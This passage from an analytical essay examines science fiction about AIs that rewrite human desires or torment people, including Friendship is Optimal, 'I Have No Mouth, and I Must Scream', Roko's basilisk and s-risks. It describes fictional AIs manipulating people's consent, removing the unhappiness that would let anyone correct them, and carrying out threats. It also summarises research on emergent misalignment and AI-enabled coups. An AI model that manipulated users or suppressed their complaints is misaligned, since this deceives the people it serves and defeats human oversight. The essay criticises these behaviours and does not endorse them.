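| Builds two rooms and makes her want four fewer | 130 |

Combining building and alteration takes the fewest units. The machine builds as long as the next room takes fewer than 25 units, then alters the woman so that she wants only the six rooms she has. Such a machine might look like a benefactor for years, because it would start altering people only when the easy improvements had run out. As it got better at altering minds, it would start sooner. If removing her wish for a room took only 5 units, it would build nothing.

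A machine that scores a point for every satisfied desire could also raise its score by giving people new desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to improve your life by addicting you to a drug that gives no pleasure, and promises you a free dose every morning. You would wake each day with an overwhelming desire and satisfy it at once, but hardly anyone would think that your life had improved.

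Programmers could forbid the machine to change anyone's desires, which amounts to giving that method an infinite penalty. They would then have to hope that the machine found no other shortcut.

### Happiness by law

James Gunn's novel *The Joy Makers* (1961) combines three magazine stories from 1955, set centuries apart. In the first, a company called Hedonics, Inc. promises to make people happy or give them their money back. According to a reader's review (BigEnk, 2024), the price is everything a customer owns or will ever own. Josh Hunt, a manufacturer with ulcers, union trouble and a marriage he is tired of, thinks the offer is a swindle and turns it down. When he changes his mind, the company refuses to take him as a customer.

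By the next story, the law requires happiness. Professional "hedonists", part doctor and part psychiatrist, look after everyone's state of mind. One of them, Morgan, discovers that the rest have gone wrong by substituting "pleasure" for "happiness", as Kirkus Reviews puts it. One would expect this from the model, since pleasure is much easier to supply. A blurb on PaperBackSwap's *The Joy Makers* page asks whether, under such a law, it matters "if you're getting what you want, or happy with what you have".

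Morgan escapes to help settle Venus, where life is hard. Much later, a colonist returns to Earth and finds that a machine has taken over the hedonists' work. To keep people happy, it floats them in womb-like cells, where they feel blissful and do nothing.

Hedonics' first customers consent by signing a contract, their descendants must obey a law, and by the end people can no longer consent to anything. Gunn presents these people as having lost effort and curiosity, and contrasts them with the colonists, who are often unhappy but can still build a world. Science Fiction Ruminations (2012) calls the book largely a satire that pushes its point to an extreme, which seems right. The book still fairly depicts how a society could reach a terrible state through steps that each pleased most of the people who took them.

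### Machines that leave desires alone

Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. Its supercomputer, Prime Intellect, follows a version of Asimov's Three Laws, so it must prevent harm to people and obey them unless obeying would lead to harm. When it discovers how to rearrange matter at will, it moves everyone into an artificial world without asking. People there can have almost anything, including a new body, but they cannot die.

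Caroline, who was very old and dying of cancer, regains her health and youth and resents it. She becomes famous for competing in contests where people die in elaborate and painful ways. The machine agrees not to intervene until she dies, and then revives her.

Prime Intellect can give people good circumstances with almost no effort, but Caroline is still dissatisfied because she wants a life in which danger is real. Prime Intellect can't give her that life because it must prevent harm. If its goal had been to satisfy her, its only remaining option would have been to change her.

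Caroline and Lawrence, the machine's inventor, eventually convince it that it has harmed the people it meant to protect. It gives way, and the two wake up in a wilderness where they will grow old. Williams presents risk and consequence as what people had lost, but he acknowledges that restoring them ends everybody else's paradise. He apparently wasn't satisfied with this solution himself. In a note about a planned sequel, he wrote that everybody would wake up back in the artificial world, where two new characters would succeed "where Caroline and Lawrence failed".

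In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a man builds an AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions to keep it from taking shortcuts. The AI must not lie, arrange people's lives from outside, or tamper with their minds.

Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars beside an impossibly attractive woman who was created five minutes earlier. The AI, which appears as a withered old figure, explains that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible without changes to their minds, which it will not make. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women to Venus, and created ideal partners for both. It has also altered Stephen's body so that he will not age, his injuries will heal, and he can thrive on cake.

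Because the machine can't alter people's desires, it has given every married person a new partner instead. It doesn't ask for consent because nothing on its list requires it to. It predicts that people will be considerably happier within about a week, so it is relying on them to get used to their new lives, as people usually do. The woman in the cell is in a stranger position than Stephen because the AI made her with wishes that already suited her circumstances.

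Stephen has lost his wife and daughter and has no say in the matter. The AI admits that it knows exactly how people would have wanted it programmed, and that it was not programmed to care. One precaution partly works. The AI must shut down, without reversing anything it has done, once 90 per cent of humanity has asked it to die, and 89.8 per cent already have.

Readers who discussed the story online tried to improve on the 107 precautions. One suggested wishing for a future that would never make him regret the wish, but another pointed out that the genie could grant this simply by removing his capacity for regret.

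### Friendship and ponies

"Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. A programmer named Hanna builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game set in Equestria, the ponies' country. CelestAI's goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It concludes that it can do this far better for minds inside its own computers, so it invents uploading, which destroys the original body, and starts persuading everyone to upload.

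Hanna required CelestAI to get people's spoken or written consent before uploading them or altering their minds. But TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopaedia, notes that the consent need not be informed, and that the right words count even from someone in no state to choose. Lars, who made his money from the game and despises ponies, agrees to be uploaded after CelestAI gets him drunk.

Lars then has a miserable month as a pony called Hoppy Times, until he asks CelestAI to alter him so that he enjoys it. He learns that CelestAI could have offered this at the start, but that he would have refused. He angrily asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it did arrange things that way.

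Most of humanity uploads and the rest die out. CelestAI then turns the Earth, and later whole galaxies, into computers to run Equestria. It uploads one alien species that happens to meet its definition of a human being and uses others as raw material. Iceman presents the losses as mostly hidden from the ponies. They are happy, and almost certainly none of them will ever discover what is happening to the rest of the universe or be able to stop it.

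Iceman doesn't regard the story as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he wrote that no existing AI looked like CelestAI, because developers don't give a system a goal of that kind and leave it to work out the rest. He was right about how developers make these systems, although many more of them act on their own now than in 2023. But the incentive to change people doesn't depend on a written goal. If developers reward a system whenever its users approve, it can earn the reward by serving them better or by making them easier to please.

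### The Borg

The Borg of *Star Trek*, who first appeared in 1989, are probably the best-known altered people in science fiction. They capture people, fit them with machine parts and link their minds into a single collective. Their goal is to reach perfection by absorbing the abilities of other species, not to make anyone happy.

The Borg's machine parts look horrifying, but losing control of one's own actions is worse. Captain Picard of the *Enterprise* has lived with an artificial heart since his youth and hardly minds it. After his crew rescues him, he weeps because the Borg used him against his own side and he could not stop them.

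Seven of Nine, in *Star Trek: Voyager*, was a small child when the Borg took her. When Captain Janeway cuts her off from the collective, she demands to go back and accuses Janeway of being no better than the Borg for refusing her the choice. Later she comes to value being an individual. She approves of each condition once she has lived in it long enough, so her approval alone doesn't show which was better for her.

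### If they are content, what is wrong?

An obvious objection to these alterations is that nobody agreed to them. This applies to the people in Gunn's cells and to those whom Williamson's humanoids operate on for being unhappy. It applies less well to Lars, because by the time he asks for the change he is sober, knows what it will do and wants it badly. CelestAI has not lied to him about any of it, but has arranged his situation so that he would ask.

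A stricter rule could require that people understand the change and that nobody has manipulated them into it. A superintelligence would still decide which true things to mention, and when. If it could predict how a person would respond to each possible conversation, it would be choosing her answer when it chose the conversation. Her agreement would then seem to add nothing, unless she could get advice from somebody the machine didn't control.

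People must also be able to withdraw their consent. Joshua Greene's imaginary company interrupts its customers' simulations every ten years, which would give them a real choice about whether to continue. This precaution is useless for people whose desires have been changed, because the alteration determines their answer. The company might restore a customer's old desires for an afternoon and ask her then. But if she said that she hated what she had become, and said the opposite once her new desires were back, both answers would be sincere and there would be no neutral person to choose between them.

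Some philosophers would say that the person before such an alteration and the person after it are two different people, or nearly so. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the psychological links between a person at one time and at another, made up of memory, intention, belief and desire. There can be many or few of these links, so survival can be a matter of degree. If a machine cuts enough of them at once, the original person has largely gone, even though whoever wakes up is content. Greenblatt counted changes that drastic as deaths.

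This is a good objection to drastic changes, but a small alteration might be the most dangerous. Suppose a machine removed people's desire to govern themselves and changed nothing else. They would keep their memories, their sense of humor and their love for their children. By Parfit's measure, they would have changed less than most teenagers do in a year, so a machine could make all of humanity content to be ruled while leaving nearly everyone's identity intact.

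The strongest objection, I think many philosophers would agree, has to do with what people would endorse on reflection.

 

On this view, an alteration is acceptable only if the person would have approved of it beforehand, knowing all the facts and with time to think. Her approval afterwards doesn't count, because a machine that can make her like six rooms can also make her like having been altered. The test rules out removing people's wish to govern themselves, because most people would reject that change if they understood it. It would allow removing an addict's craving if the addict had wanted to lose it for years.

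A machine could apply this test. The AI in Yudkowsky's story already knows what people would have wanted, and only lacks a reason to act on it. But people's first reactions are a poor guide to what they would decide after long thought. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that even a successful future would shock people from this century in some way if they arrived without time to adapt. Different ways of reflecting might also lead the same person to different conclusions. Soares's worry about changes that people accept one step at a time also applies to reflection, particularly if a machine arranges the steps.

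### Schools and hospitals

Schools and doctors also change what people want, often without their consent. Schools teach children to read without asking them, and those children may want books for the rest of their lives. Psychiatrists sometimes treat severely ill patients against their will, and some of those patients are grateful afterwards. If these changes are acceptable, it isn't always wrong to change someone's desires without asking.

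In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster distinguished two ways in which people adjust their desires to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour, without noticing why his opinion has changed. A Stoic or a Buddhist might instead train herself to want what is possible, knowing what she is doing and why. Lars's case is an awkward mixture of the two, since he chose the change himself but somebody else had arranged the choice.

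Elster's distinction doesn't help much with the child, who isn't training herself. What she can do afterwards matters more. Someone who can read can find out that her teachers were wrong, and may come to reject much of what they wanted for her. Good treatment for depression likewise leaves a patient able to grieve when her husband dies and to complain about her doctor. In both cases, the person's feelings still respond to how her life is going.

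After his operation, Sledge, who invented the humanoids, would be cheerful whatever they did to him, so his cheerfulness is no evidence that they are treating him well. Unhappiness is one of the main ways people discover that something has gone wrong, and a machine that removes it also removes the complaints that might have led someone to correct the machine. Altering desires could therefore make a bad future permanent, which is why Ord's desired dystopia deserves to be taken seriously.

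A lot of real schooling fails the same test. A school that teaches children never to question their rulers does slowly and unreliably what a machine might do quickly and reliably. The comparison with education shows that an alteration could be good if it left people better able to judge their own lives, even if a machine carried it out, but it doesn't excuse alteration in general.

### The case for Equestria

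*MLP*, a long essay on the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers of "Friendship is Optimal" split evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. One comment it quotes as typical said that Equestria "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". TV Tropes treats the favourable reading as a misunderstanding, because Iceman meant the story as cosmic horror. But his intention doesn't settle whether the people in the story are well off.

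Their case is better than it first appears. CelestAI cures the dying and takes in a girl whose mother abuses her. It also aims to satisfy people's values, which is a much richer goal than giving them pleasure. David, a student who becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks, has to learn magic from scratch, probably because he values working things out for himself. A person who cared about difficulty would get difficulties, and someone like Caroline might be happier in Equestria than under Prime Intellect. CelestAI even lets some people die if they ask and it judges that this would satisfy their values.

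*Friendship is Optimal*, a post named after the story and published on a forum for another fictional universe, argues that the story's people were absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who builds a superintelligence carelessly. Their minds carry on in recognisable form, and their values are satisfied. The post still argues for tighter rules on consent. That luck is a reason to prefer Equestria to extinction, but someone could accept this without thinking Equestria is a future worth aiming for.

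CelestAI's goal also has a flaw that most of the people who benefit from it will never notice. CelestAI satisfies values only through friendship and ponies, so it has a reason to change anyone whose values don't fit. Everyone who uploads comes out finding ponies attractive. Many readers would accept that change in exchange for immortality, and might still accept it after long reflection. But CelestAI needs only their consent, so it never has to find out whether reflection would change their minds.

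Even if every pony's life is excellent, their contentment can't justify what CelestAI does outside Equestria, where it destroys whole species because Hanna's definition of a human being left them out. A citizen who learned of this might well want to stop it, but she would have no power to do so. If the knowledge made her miserable enough, CelestAI could offer to change her so that she no longer minded.

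## People tormented by machines

CelestAI would offer to change a miserable pony so that she no longer minded. AM, the computer in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", has a similar power over minds and uses it to make its captives' lives worse.

### A computer that hates

During a third world war that has become too complicated for people to direct, the United States, Russia and China each build a vast underground computer to run it. The American computer, AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, and kills everybody on Earth except four men and a woman. When the story opens, AM has kept these five alive inside its tunnels for 109 years, half starved and unable to kill themselves.

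AM has also spoiled whatever was best in them. Benny was a brilliant scientist and now has an ape's body and hardly any mind. Gorrister, once an idealist and a pacifist, no longer cares about anything. AM has given Ellen a sexual compulsion, and the men alternately protect and abuse her. Ted, the narrator, insists that AM has left his mind alone and that the others hate him for it, which suggests that AM has made him paranoid.

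AM needs nothing from these people. *The Pain of Thinking at Light Speed*, an academic essay on the story, quotes AM telling them that engraving the word "hate" on every minute stretch of its hundreds of millions of miles of circuits would not express a billionth of what it feels. Ted concludes that AM is taking revenge on humans because they gave it enormous intelligence but built it for war, leaving it trapped and unable to go anywhere or create anything. Ted is an unreliable witness, but Ellison gave much the same explanation in an interview, where he compared AM to a child whose family ignores it.

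This explanation fits a person better than a machine. A prisoner resents his cell because he already wants to be somewhere else. Engineers building a war computer would want it to defeat enemies. They would have no reason to give it a wish to travel or a tendency to blame its makers, and intelligence alone wouldn't produce either.

*The Pain of Thinking at Light Speed* looks for the cause in AM's speed. AM thinks almost instantly but can act only as fast as physical objects can move, and the essay infers that life must be endless suffering for AM too. That doesn't follow, because waiting is unpleasant for people only when they get bored, whereas a computer could stop calculating until there was something to do. It would notice the gap no more than Durham's Copy does in *Permutation City*. AM's thoughts wouldn't be instantaneous either. Light takes about nine minutes to travel 100 million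 miles, and a signal that had to pass through all of AM's circuits would take longer.

The essay points out that the gap between thinking and acting helps explain the ending. Nimdok, the fifth prisoner, thinks there is canned food in ice caves a hundred miles away. After a dreadful journey, the prisoners find the cans but nothing to open them with. Benny starts eating Gorrister's face. Gorrister's screams bring down spikes of ice from the roof, and Ted realises that although AM prevents suicide, it may be too slow to prevent murder. He stabs Benny and Gorrister with the ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen. Although AM can keep a living body going indefinitely, it can't revive the four dead prisoners.

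AM takes revenge on Ted by turning him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot hurt itself, and by distorting his sense of time until he needs months to think the word "now". His one comfort is that the other four are out of AM's reach. Ellison described the killings as something unspeakable done out of kindness. They succeed only because the victims have bodies. If the five had been uploads, AM could have restored the dead from saved copies.

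### A game and a circus

Ellison helped turn the story into a computer game in 1995 and voiced AM. His co-writer, David Sears, asked why AM had saved these particular people, which the story doesn't explain. In answer, they gave each prisoner a painful or guilty past, which AM uses to build a private ordeal. Nimdok becomes a former Nazi doctor whose research AM uses to prolong its captives' lives. Because the ordeals fit the prisoners' faults and fears, AM's cruelty looks more like punishment than it does in the story.

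Players who make their characters behave decently have a better chance of defeating AM. In the most hopeful of the seven endings, AM shuts down for good and 750 people frozen on the Moon wake up to rebuild humanity. AM's reign would then be an endurable disaster by Bostrom's definition, despite the billions of dead. Ellison still maintained in 2013 that nobody could really win.

*The Amazing Digital Circus*, an Australian animated web series that ran from October 2023 to June 2026, has reached a much larger audience. Its first episode alone has about 441 million views. Six people are stuck in a cartoonish virtual circus run by an AI ringmaster called Caine. Gooseworx, the series' creator, based Caine on AM but made him "a fun-loving wacky little guy" instead of an embodiment of hatred.

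For most of *The Amazing Digital Circus*, Caine wants only to keep his guests entertained. He sends them on daily adventures that frighten and exhaust them. People who break down under the strain "abstract" into mindless monsters, which he locks in a cellar. Because his guests long for an exit, he makes them a door, but he never decides what to put behind it. Later he stages an escape attempt as one more adventure, and can't understand why they are furious to learn it was fake. A ComicBook.com ranking of the characters' endings, also titled *The Amazing Digital Circus*, describes him as too fixed on his purpose to notice how badly he treats people. He becomes deliberately cruel only near the end, when he can no longer ignore how much they dislike his work.

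Kinger, who turns out to be one of Caine's programmers, accidentally deletes him. Kinger has also learned that he and the others are copies made from brain scans. The original people are still living outside, so the copies have no bodies to go back to. Caine eventually returns from the void, apologises, and gives them control of the circus. According to The Direct's *Amazing Digital Circus Episode 9 Spoilers & Leaks Get Official Response*, some fans were disappointed that escape had never been possible. Gooseworx wanted viewers to conclude that "there's meaning to be found in a stagnant life."

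The ComicBook.com ranking says Caine gets off too lightly, but punishing him would have done little for the people in the circus. They are safer because he no longer has the power to act on his anger. His apology alone wouldn't have protected them, since he could have lost his temper again.

### Hells that people build

In Banks's Culture novel *Surface Detail* (2010), the tormentors are civilisations rather than a hateful machine. Many civilisations can record a person's mind at death and run it in a virtual afterlife, and some build Hells where they torment the dead for their sins. Opponents and defenders of the Hells have agreed to settle their dispute with a simulated war, which the opponents are losing.

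Prin and Chay, two academics from an elephant-like species, smuggle themselves into their own people's Hell to collect evidence against it. Prin gets out but has to leave Chay behind. Chay loses all hope and stops believing that there was ever a world outside. To make her hope again, the demon in charge lets her live out a whole simulated life in a religious retreat, then brings her back. Ellison's prisoners are also kept hoping, and walk a hundred miles for canned food. A tormentor with unlimited time has to keep supplying small hopes, or the victims may stop caring what happens to them.

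The demons are part of the simulation, and living people decided that it should exist. Its defenders argue that their citizens would behave badly without the fear of Hell. Joiler Veppers, a businessman from another civilisation, secretly houses most of the machines that run the Hells, for money rather than to punish sin.

Deterrence is a weak argument for real torment. Hell can deter only living people who believe in it, so a government could get the same effect from a convincing fake in which nobody suffers. Even a real Hell might add little to ordinary policing. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence.

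Someone who accepted all this might still want the Hells to continue because he believed that sinners deserve them. That belief is more dangerous than the argument from deterrence, since no evidence about crime rates could count against it. It is also common. Many people who aren't at all sadistic have believed in eternal punishment and thought it just, although they have had no way to build a hell themselves.

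### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user of LessWrong called Roko described a future AI that would also use torment as a deterrent, but against people who lived before it existed. Others named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look, because only people who have heard of the threat are supposed to be in danger from it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One day there will be a superintelligent AI that wants what is good for humanity.
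2. The earlier it arrives, the more people it can save, so it would prefer that people in its past had worked hard to build it.
3. It will be able to punish those who knew this and didn't help, if necessary by making copies of them and tormenting the copies.
4. If people today can foresee that it would do this, some of them will help in order to avoid it.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to carry out the punishment.
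6. So anyone who has understood the argument should start helping.

Roko apparently meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. The third premise is stranger than the others but not the weakest, because a person might reasonably dread the torture of a copy that remembered being her, even if she would be dead by then and feel nothing.

The argument fails mainly between the fourth premise and the fifth. Suppose arriving earlier is worth *B* to the AI, and punishing one person uses resources worth *c*. Let *r* be how much more likely that person is to help if the AI will punish her than if it won't. Punishment is worthwhile, roughly, only if *r* × *B* is greater than *c*. But by the time the AI can punish her, she has already either helped or not, and nothing it does can change that. So *r* appears to be zero, which would make the punishment a waste.

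To get around this, Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined any accurate prediction of that choice. Newcomb's problem shows why someone might want such a theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box containing £1,000. A very reliable predictor has put £1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are fixed before you choose, but people who take only the closed box tend to leave much richer.

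The predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the chooser extremely well. In Roko's, the AI is the chooser and the predictor is an ordinary person living decades earlier. She would have to work out in detail how a superintelligence that nobody has designed yet will reason, which she can't do. Her decision will depend on her own guesses, which would be the same whether or not the AI eventually punished anyone, so *r* is still about zero.

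She could also resolve to ignore such threats. An AI that could reconstruct her well enough to punish her would know about her resolution and that threatening her was pointless. And if a future AI might punish people for failing to build it, another might punish them for building its rival. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God to avoid hell, have long made the same objection about rival gods.

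Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong the year before, rejected the argument for some of these reasons. He also called Roko an idiot, deleted the post, and banned the subject from the site for five years. Roko had mentioned that the idea had given someone nightmares, and Yudkowsky feared that some variant of it might work. The ban probably did more than the argument to make the basilisk famous, because readers elsewhere learned that a group that prided itself on rationality considered an idea too dangerous to discuss. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and in 2018 a joke about it brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together.

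There is little evidence that many people were ever frightened. Gwern, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, remarked that everyone seemed to know who believed in the basilisk, though they had never met a believer. But a few people do seem to have been afraid. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 on Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, who had written that unfriendly AIs would torture her for ever if she kept trying to save the world. Her fear was nearly the reverse of Roko's idea, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little.

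### Malice, accident and conflict

Researchers who study s-risks (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far on Earth) say their concern is unlike Pascal's wager. Daniel argues that the wager singles out one kind of hell based on one ancient collection of books, without good reason to consider it more likely than the alternatives. His argument starts from two technologies that many people already expect for other reasons, superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can suffer, and he describes three ways these could lead to an s-risk.

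The first is evil intent, which he considers only a tiny part of the problem. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build an AI whose goal is to cause suffering, or deliberately create large numbers of suffering minds.

An accident seems more plausible to him. The first artificial minds able to suffer might have no language, so people might make huge numbers of them without noticing anything wrong. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might also cause suffering without malice. It might run simulations containing conscious beings to find out whether aliens were likely to interfere with its factories, or create worker programs that learn from something like pain, as a child learns not to touch a hot plate.

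The last route is conflict, in which agents competing for the same resources may leave everyone worse off and cause suffering that none of them wants. Daniel's example of someone who causes severe suffering without valuing it is Matt in "White Christmas", who torments Greta's copy only to make her obey. Factory farming and most wars likewise don't depend on anyone enjoying the pain.

Tobias Baumann, who wrote the introductory book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), divides s-risks differently. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. In agential s-risks, someone causes harm on purpose, whether out of hatred, as punishment, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks need no agent, and would include enormous numbers of wild animals suffering on other planets. The two schemes differ mainly in how they classify threats. Baumann groups them with sadism because the harm is deliberate,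 whereas Daniel puts them under conflict because the person making the threat may not want to carry it out.

| Example | Why the suffering occurs | Daniel's route | Baumann's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM's prisoners | AM hates them | Evil intent | Agential |
| The Hells in *Surface Detail* | Societies want to deter and punish sinners | Evil intent, though the builders think it just | Agential |
| Roko's basilisk | The AI wants its threat to be believed | Conflict | Agential |
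| Caine's early adventures | He doesn't notice that his guests are miserable | Accident | Incidental |
| Pain in a paperclip maker's worker programs | It helps them to learn | Accident | Incidental |

The Hells are the fictional example closest in scale to an s-risk, because many civilisations fill them and they have no natural limit.

The routes require different precautions, and some precautions against extinction would do nothing about suffering. Daniel gives a toy example in which a superintelligence shuts itself down by default after 1,000 years. That wouldn't save the billions whom AM kills at the start, but it would eventually end Ted's suffering.

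### The stories that are harder to write

Fiction about machines that torment people nevertheless tends to be about malice. AM hates its prisoners, and the officer who sentences Joe's copy in "White Christmas" hates him too. Even Caine, who does harm by accident for most of the series, becomes a villain before the end. The best exception is qntm's "Lena", where the operators bear Acevedo no ill will and only want their drones to work.

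A purer story about accidental torment might follow an auditor at a company that runs a few trillion small programs to schedule deliveries. She notices that the programs will do almost anything to avoid a certain signal, which engineers added years ago to speed up training. She can't ask the programs whether the signal is agony or only a number, because they have no language and no information about anything except deliveries. Her colleagues aren't cruel, and several agree that someone should investigate, but turning the signal off would make parcels late.

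This would be hard to film. Ellison's story depends on Ted's narration, but none of the programs in the warehouse could narrate. A reader might finish a story about them without learning whether there were any victims. The number of victims would make it an s-risk but add little drama, because a reader can feel more for five prisoners than for a trillion programs.

A story about conflict could begin with two AIs dividing up distant territory. The first cares about suffering, so the second threatens to create a billion tormented minds unless the first gives up a tenth of its share. The first AI would rather lose the territory than let that happen, but if it gives in once, every other rival will try the same thing, so its rule is never to give in. The second AI thinks this is a bluff. When the deadline passes, carrying out the threat would gain the second AI nothing, but it does so anyway to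 avoid becoming known for making empty threats.

Both AIs have behaved fairly sensibly, and each would have preferred almost any other result. The basilisk is supposed to work in a similar way, but the threat here is much more credible because the two AIs exist at the same time, may be able to inspect each other's programs, and will meet other rivals later, so they benefit from a reputation for carrying out threats. Jones's Colossus already launches missiles to prove its threats are serious. To tell this story, a writer would only need to give Colossus an opponent that had too much to lose by giving in.

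### Cruel people with powerful machines

Daniel's low estimate for evil intent is convincing for an AI that nobody has tried to make cruel, because hurting people is a very particular goal among all those a machine might end up with. His case for also counting human malice as unlikely is weaker.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are more likely than others to seek power, and that they sometimes gain a great deal of it. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such rulers have so far depended on thousands of soldiers, officials and guards, some of whom might refuse an order or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace these people, allowing a small group, or even one person, to take over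 a country. A dictator with such systems would not have to worry about disloyal guards, and if he could upload himself, his victims could not count on his eventual death to free them.

*Trapped in the machine*, an essay comparing AM with Daly in "USS Callister", suggests that machines made in our own image might inherit some human cruelty, whatever their makers intended. Some recent experiments make this a little less fanciful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it about other things, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave human beings, or gave advice that could get the user killed. It behaved this way in about a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions. The effect disappeared when the user in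 the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security.

Nobody had trained the model to be malicious in general. It had apparently generalised from one kind of bad behaviour to the sort of character who would behave badly. The model is still very different from AM, because it can produce villainous sentences without any lasting wish to hurt anyone. But the result suggests that malice could itself arise by accident, and treating the three routes as entirely separate leaves out that possibility.

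The problem may be fairly easy to reduce. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues added to the training examples an instruction that openly asked for the bad behaviour. The trained model behaved much better once the instruction was removed, probably because it had learned to behave badly when told to, and training put less pressure on it to behave badly in general.

No such technique would stop a cruel person from giving cruel orders. The Center on Long-Term Risk writes that aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. An AI that perfectly carried out the wishes of someone like Daly would be aligned with him, but his prisoners would be better off if it had misunderstood him and pursued an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips.

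Most cruel people would presumably be satisfied with a limited number of victims, as Daly is. Suffering on a cosmic scale takes an industry or an ideology, so accidents are probably still the more likely cause. But a pain signal in a worker program only has to be strong enough to guide the program, whereas someone who wants his victims to suffer has a reason to make their pain as bad as he can. Malice could therefore account for much more of the expected suffering than one would guess from its probability, particularly if the people in charge believed, like the builders of Banks's Hells, that their victims deserved it.

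## What a story can and cannot be evidence for

Ellison chose to make the computer AM hate humans and could just as easily have given it another motive, so his story is not evidence of how likely a malicious machine is. A story may still support other claims. Its support is generally strongest for the claim that an outcome is conceivable, and weaker for claims about how it could happen, then how bad it would be, then how likely it is.

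### From conceivable to likely

A story only has to be coherent to show that an outcome is conceivable. Williamson made up everything in "With Folded Hands", but the story still refutes the claim that a machine built to keep people safe could never ruin their lives, because one consistent counterexample is enough. However, people can also conceive of things that couldn't work. Millions of viewers had no trouble imagining the power plant in *The Matrix*, which would use more energy than it produced.

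A story can also propose how the outcome could come about, but readers have to check the steps themselves, because an author can make any step succeed by writing that it did. Williamson's steps hold up well, but the step from AM's intelligence to its hatred doesn't. The technology in the stories may also be out of date. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) finds that recent writers have been curiously slow to take up machine learning, the method behind most current AI. Sledge wrote his directive in words, whereas developers now train their systems, so his mistake is only a rough guide to the mistakes they might make.

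Stories are less reliable evidence of how bad an outcome would be, because readers have only their own reactions to go on, and the author strongly influences those. Ted narrates his own torment, and the same events in a maintenance log would move nobody. Small changes in the telling can matter a great deal. In the experiments on Nozick's machine, far more people accepted when a pill replaced the tank. Still, people often can't tell whether they would mind a way of life until they have imagined it in detail, and a novel helps them do that. Sometimes a story is better evidence on this question than on the previous one, as with Ted's life, which hardly anyone doubts is dreadful, however poorly Ellison explains it.

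A story provides almost no evidence about how likely its events are. A fact is evidence for an outcome only if we would be more likely to observe it when the outcome is coming than when it isn't. Ellison would presumably have written the same story in 1967 whichever future lay ahead. A well-informed author might put a sincere forecast into a novel, but then the author's judgement is the evidence, and readers have to guess which parts of the book express it.

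### Good-story bias

People may treat stories as evidence of likelihood without meaning to. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom supposed that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. If so, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures seem familiar. He called this good-story bias, and thought it might lead people to overlook the possibility of humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That wouldn't be much fun to watch, but it may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

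His remedy was to give boring scenarios more credence and exciting ones less. This would shift probability towards risks that are hard to build a plot around. It might also raise the total for existential risks as a group, because the heroes of such films usually win, and someone brought up on them may expect a rescue as well as an invasion.

It is easy to overcorrect for this bias. Bostrom offered it as a supposition, and described the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. A scenario isn't probable just because it is dull, and people who reached their views by argument may have little to correct. Yudkowsky suggested in *Cognitive Biases* that people may also err in the other direction, underestimating the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Films might partly make up for this, but it would be a coincidence if the two errors cancelled out.

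### Generalising from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argued that correcting for particular distortions is not enough, because a storyteller has to pick one possibility while a forecaster spreads probability over many. He illustrated this with a hero whose only effective weapon is 30 per cent likely to be a titanium sword, 20 per cent likely to be a crowbar, and 45 per cent likely to be a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge.

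His most precise argument concerns how a possibility comes to deserve attention. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit claim, one so specific that its odds would start at about one in 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be one to four, and another seven bits would make the claim about 97 per cent probable. Nearly all the evidence therefore goes towards singling the claim out from the alternatives. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in pods has skipped that step and adopted a possibility the Wachowskis chose because they wanted to make a good film.

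Yudkowsky also noticed that people who don't believe a film may still reason as if its events were history from somewhere else. When he mentioned building a very intelligent AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer called Skynet turns on humanity. Similarly, when brain implants are discussed, people picture someone cold and mechanical like the fictional Borg. He once made the same mistake himself. When someone used a weak character from a novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't add much intelligence, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware.

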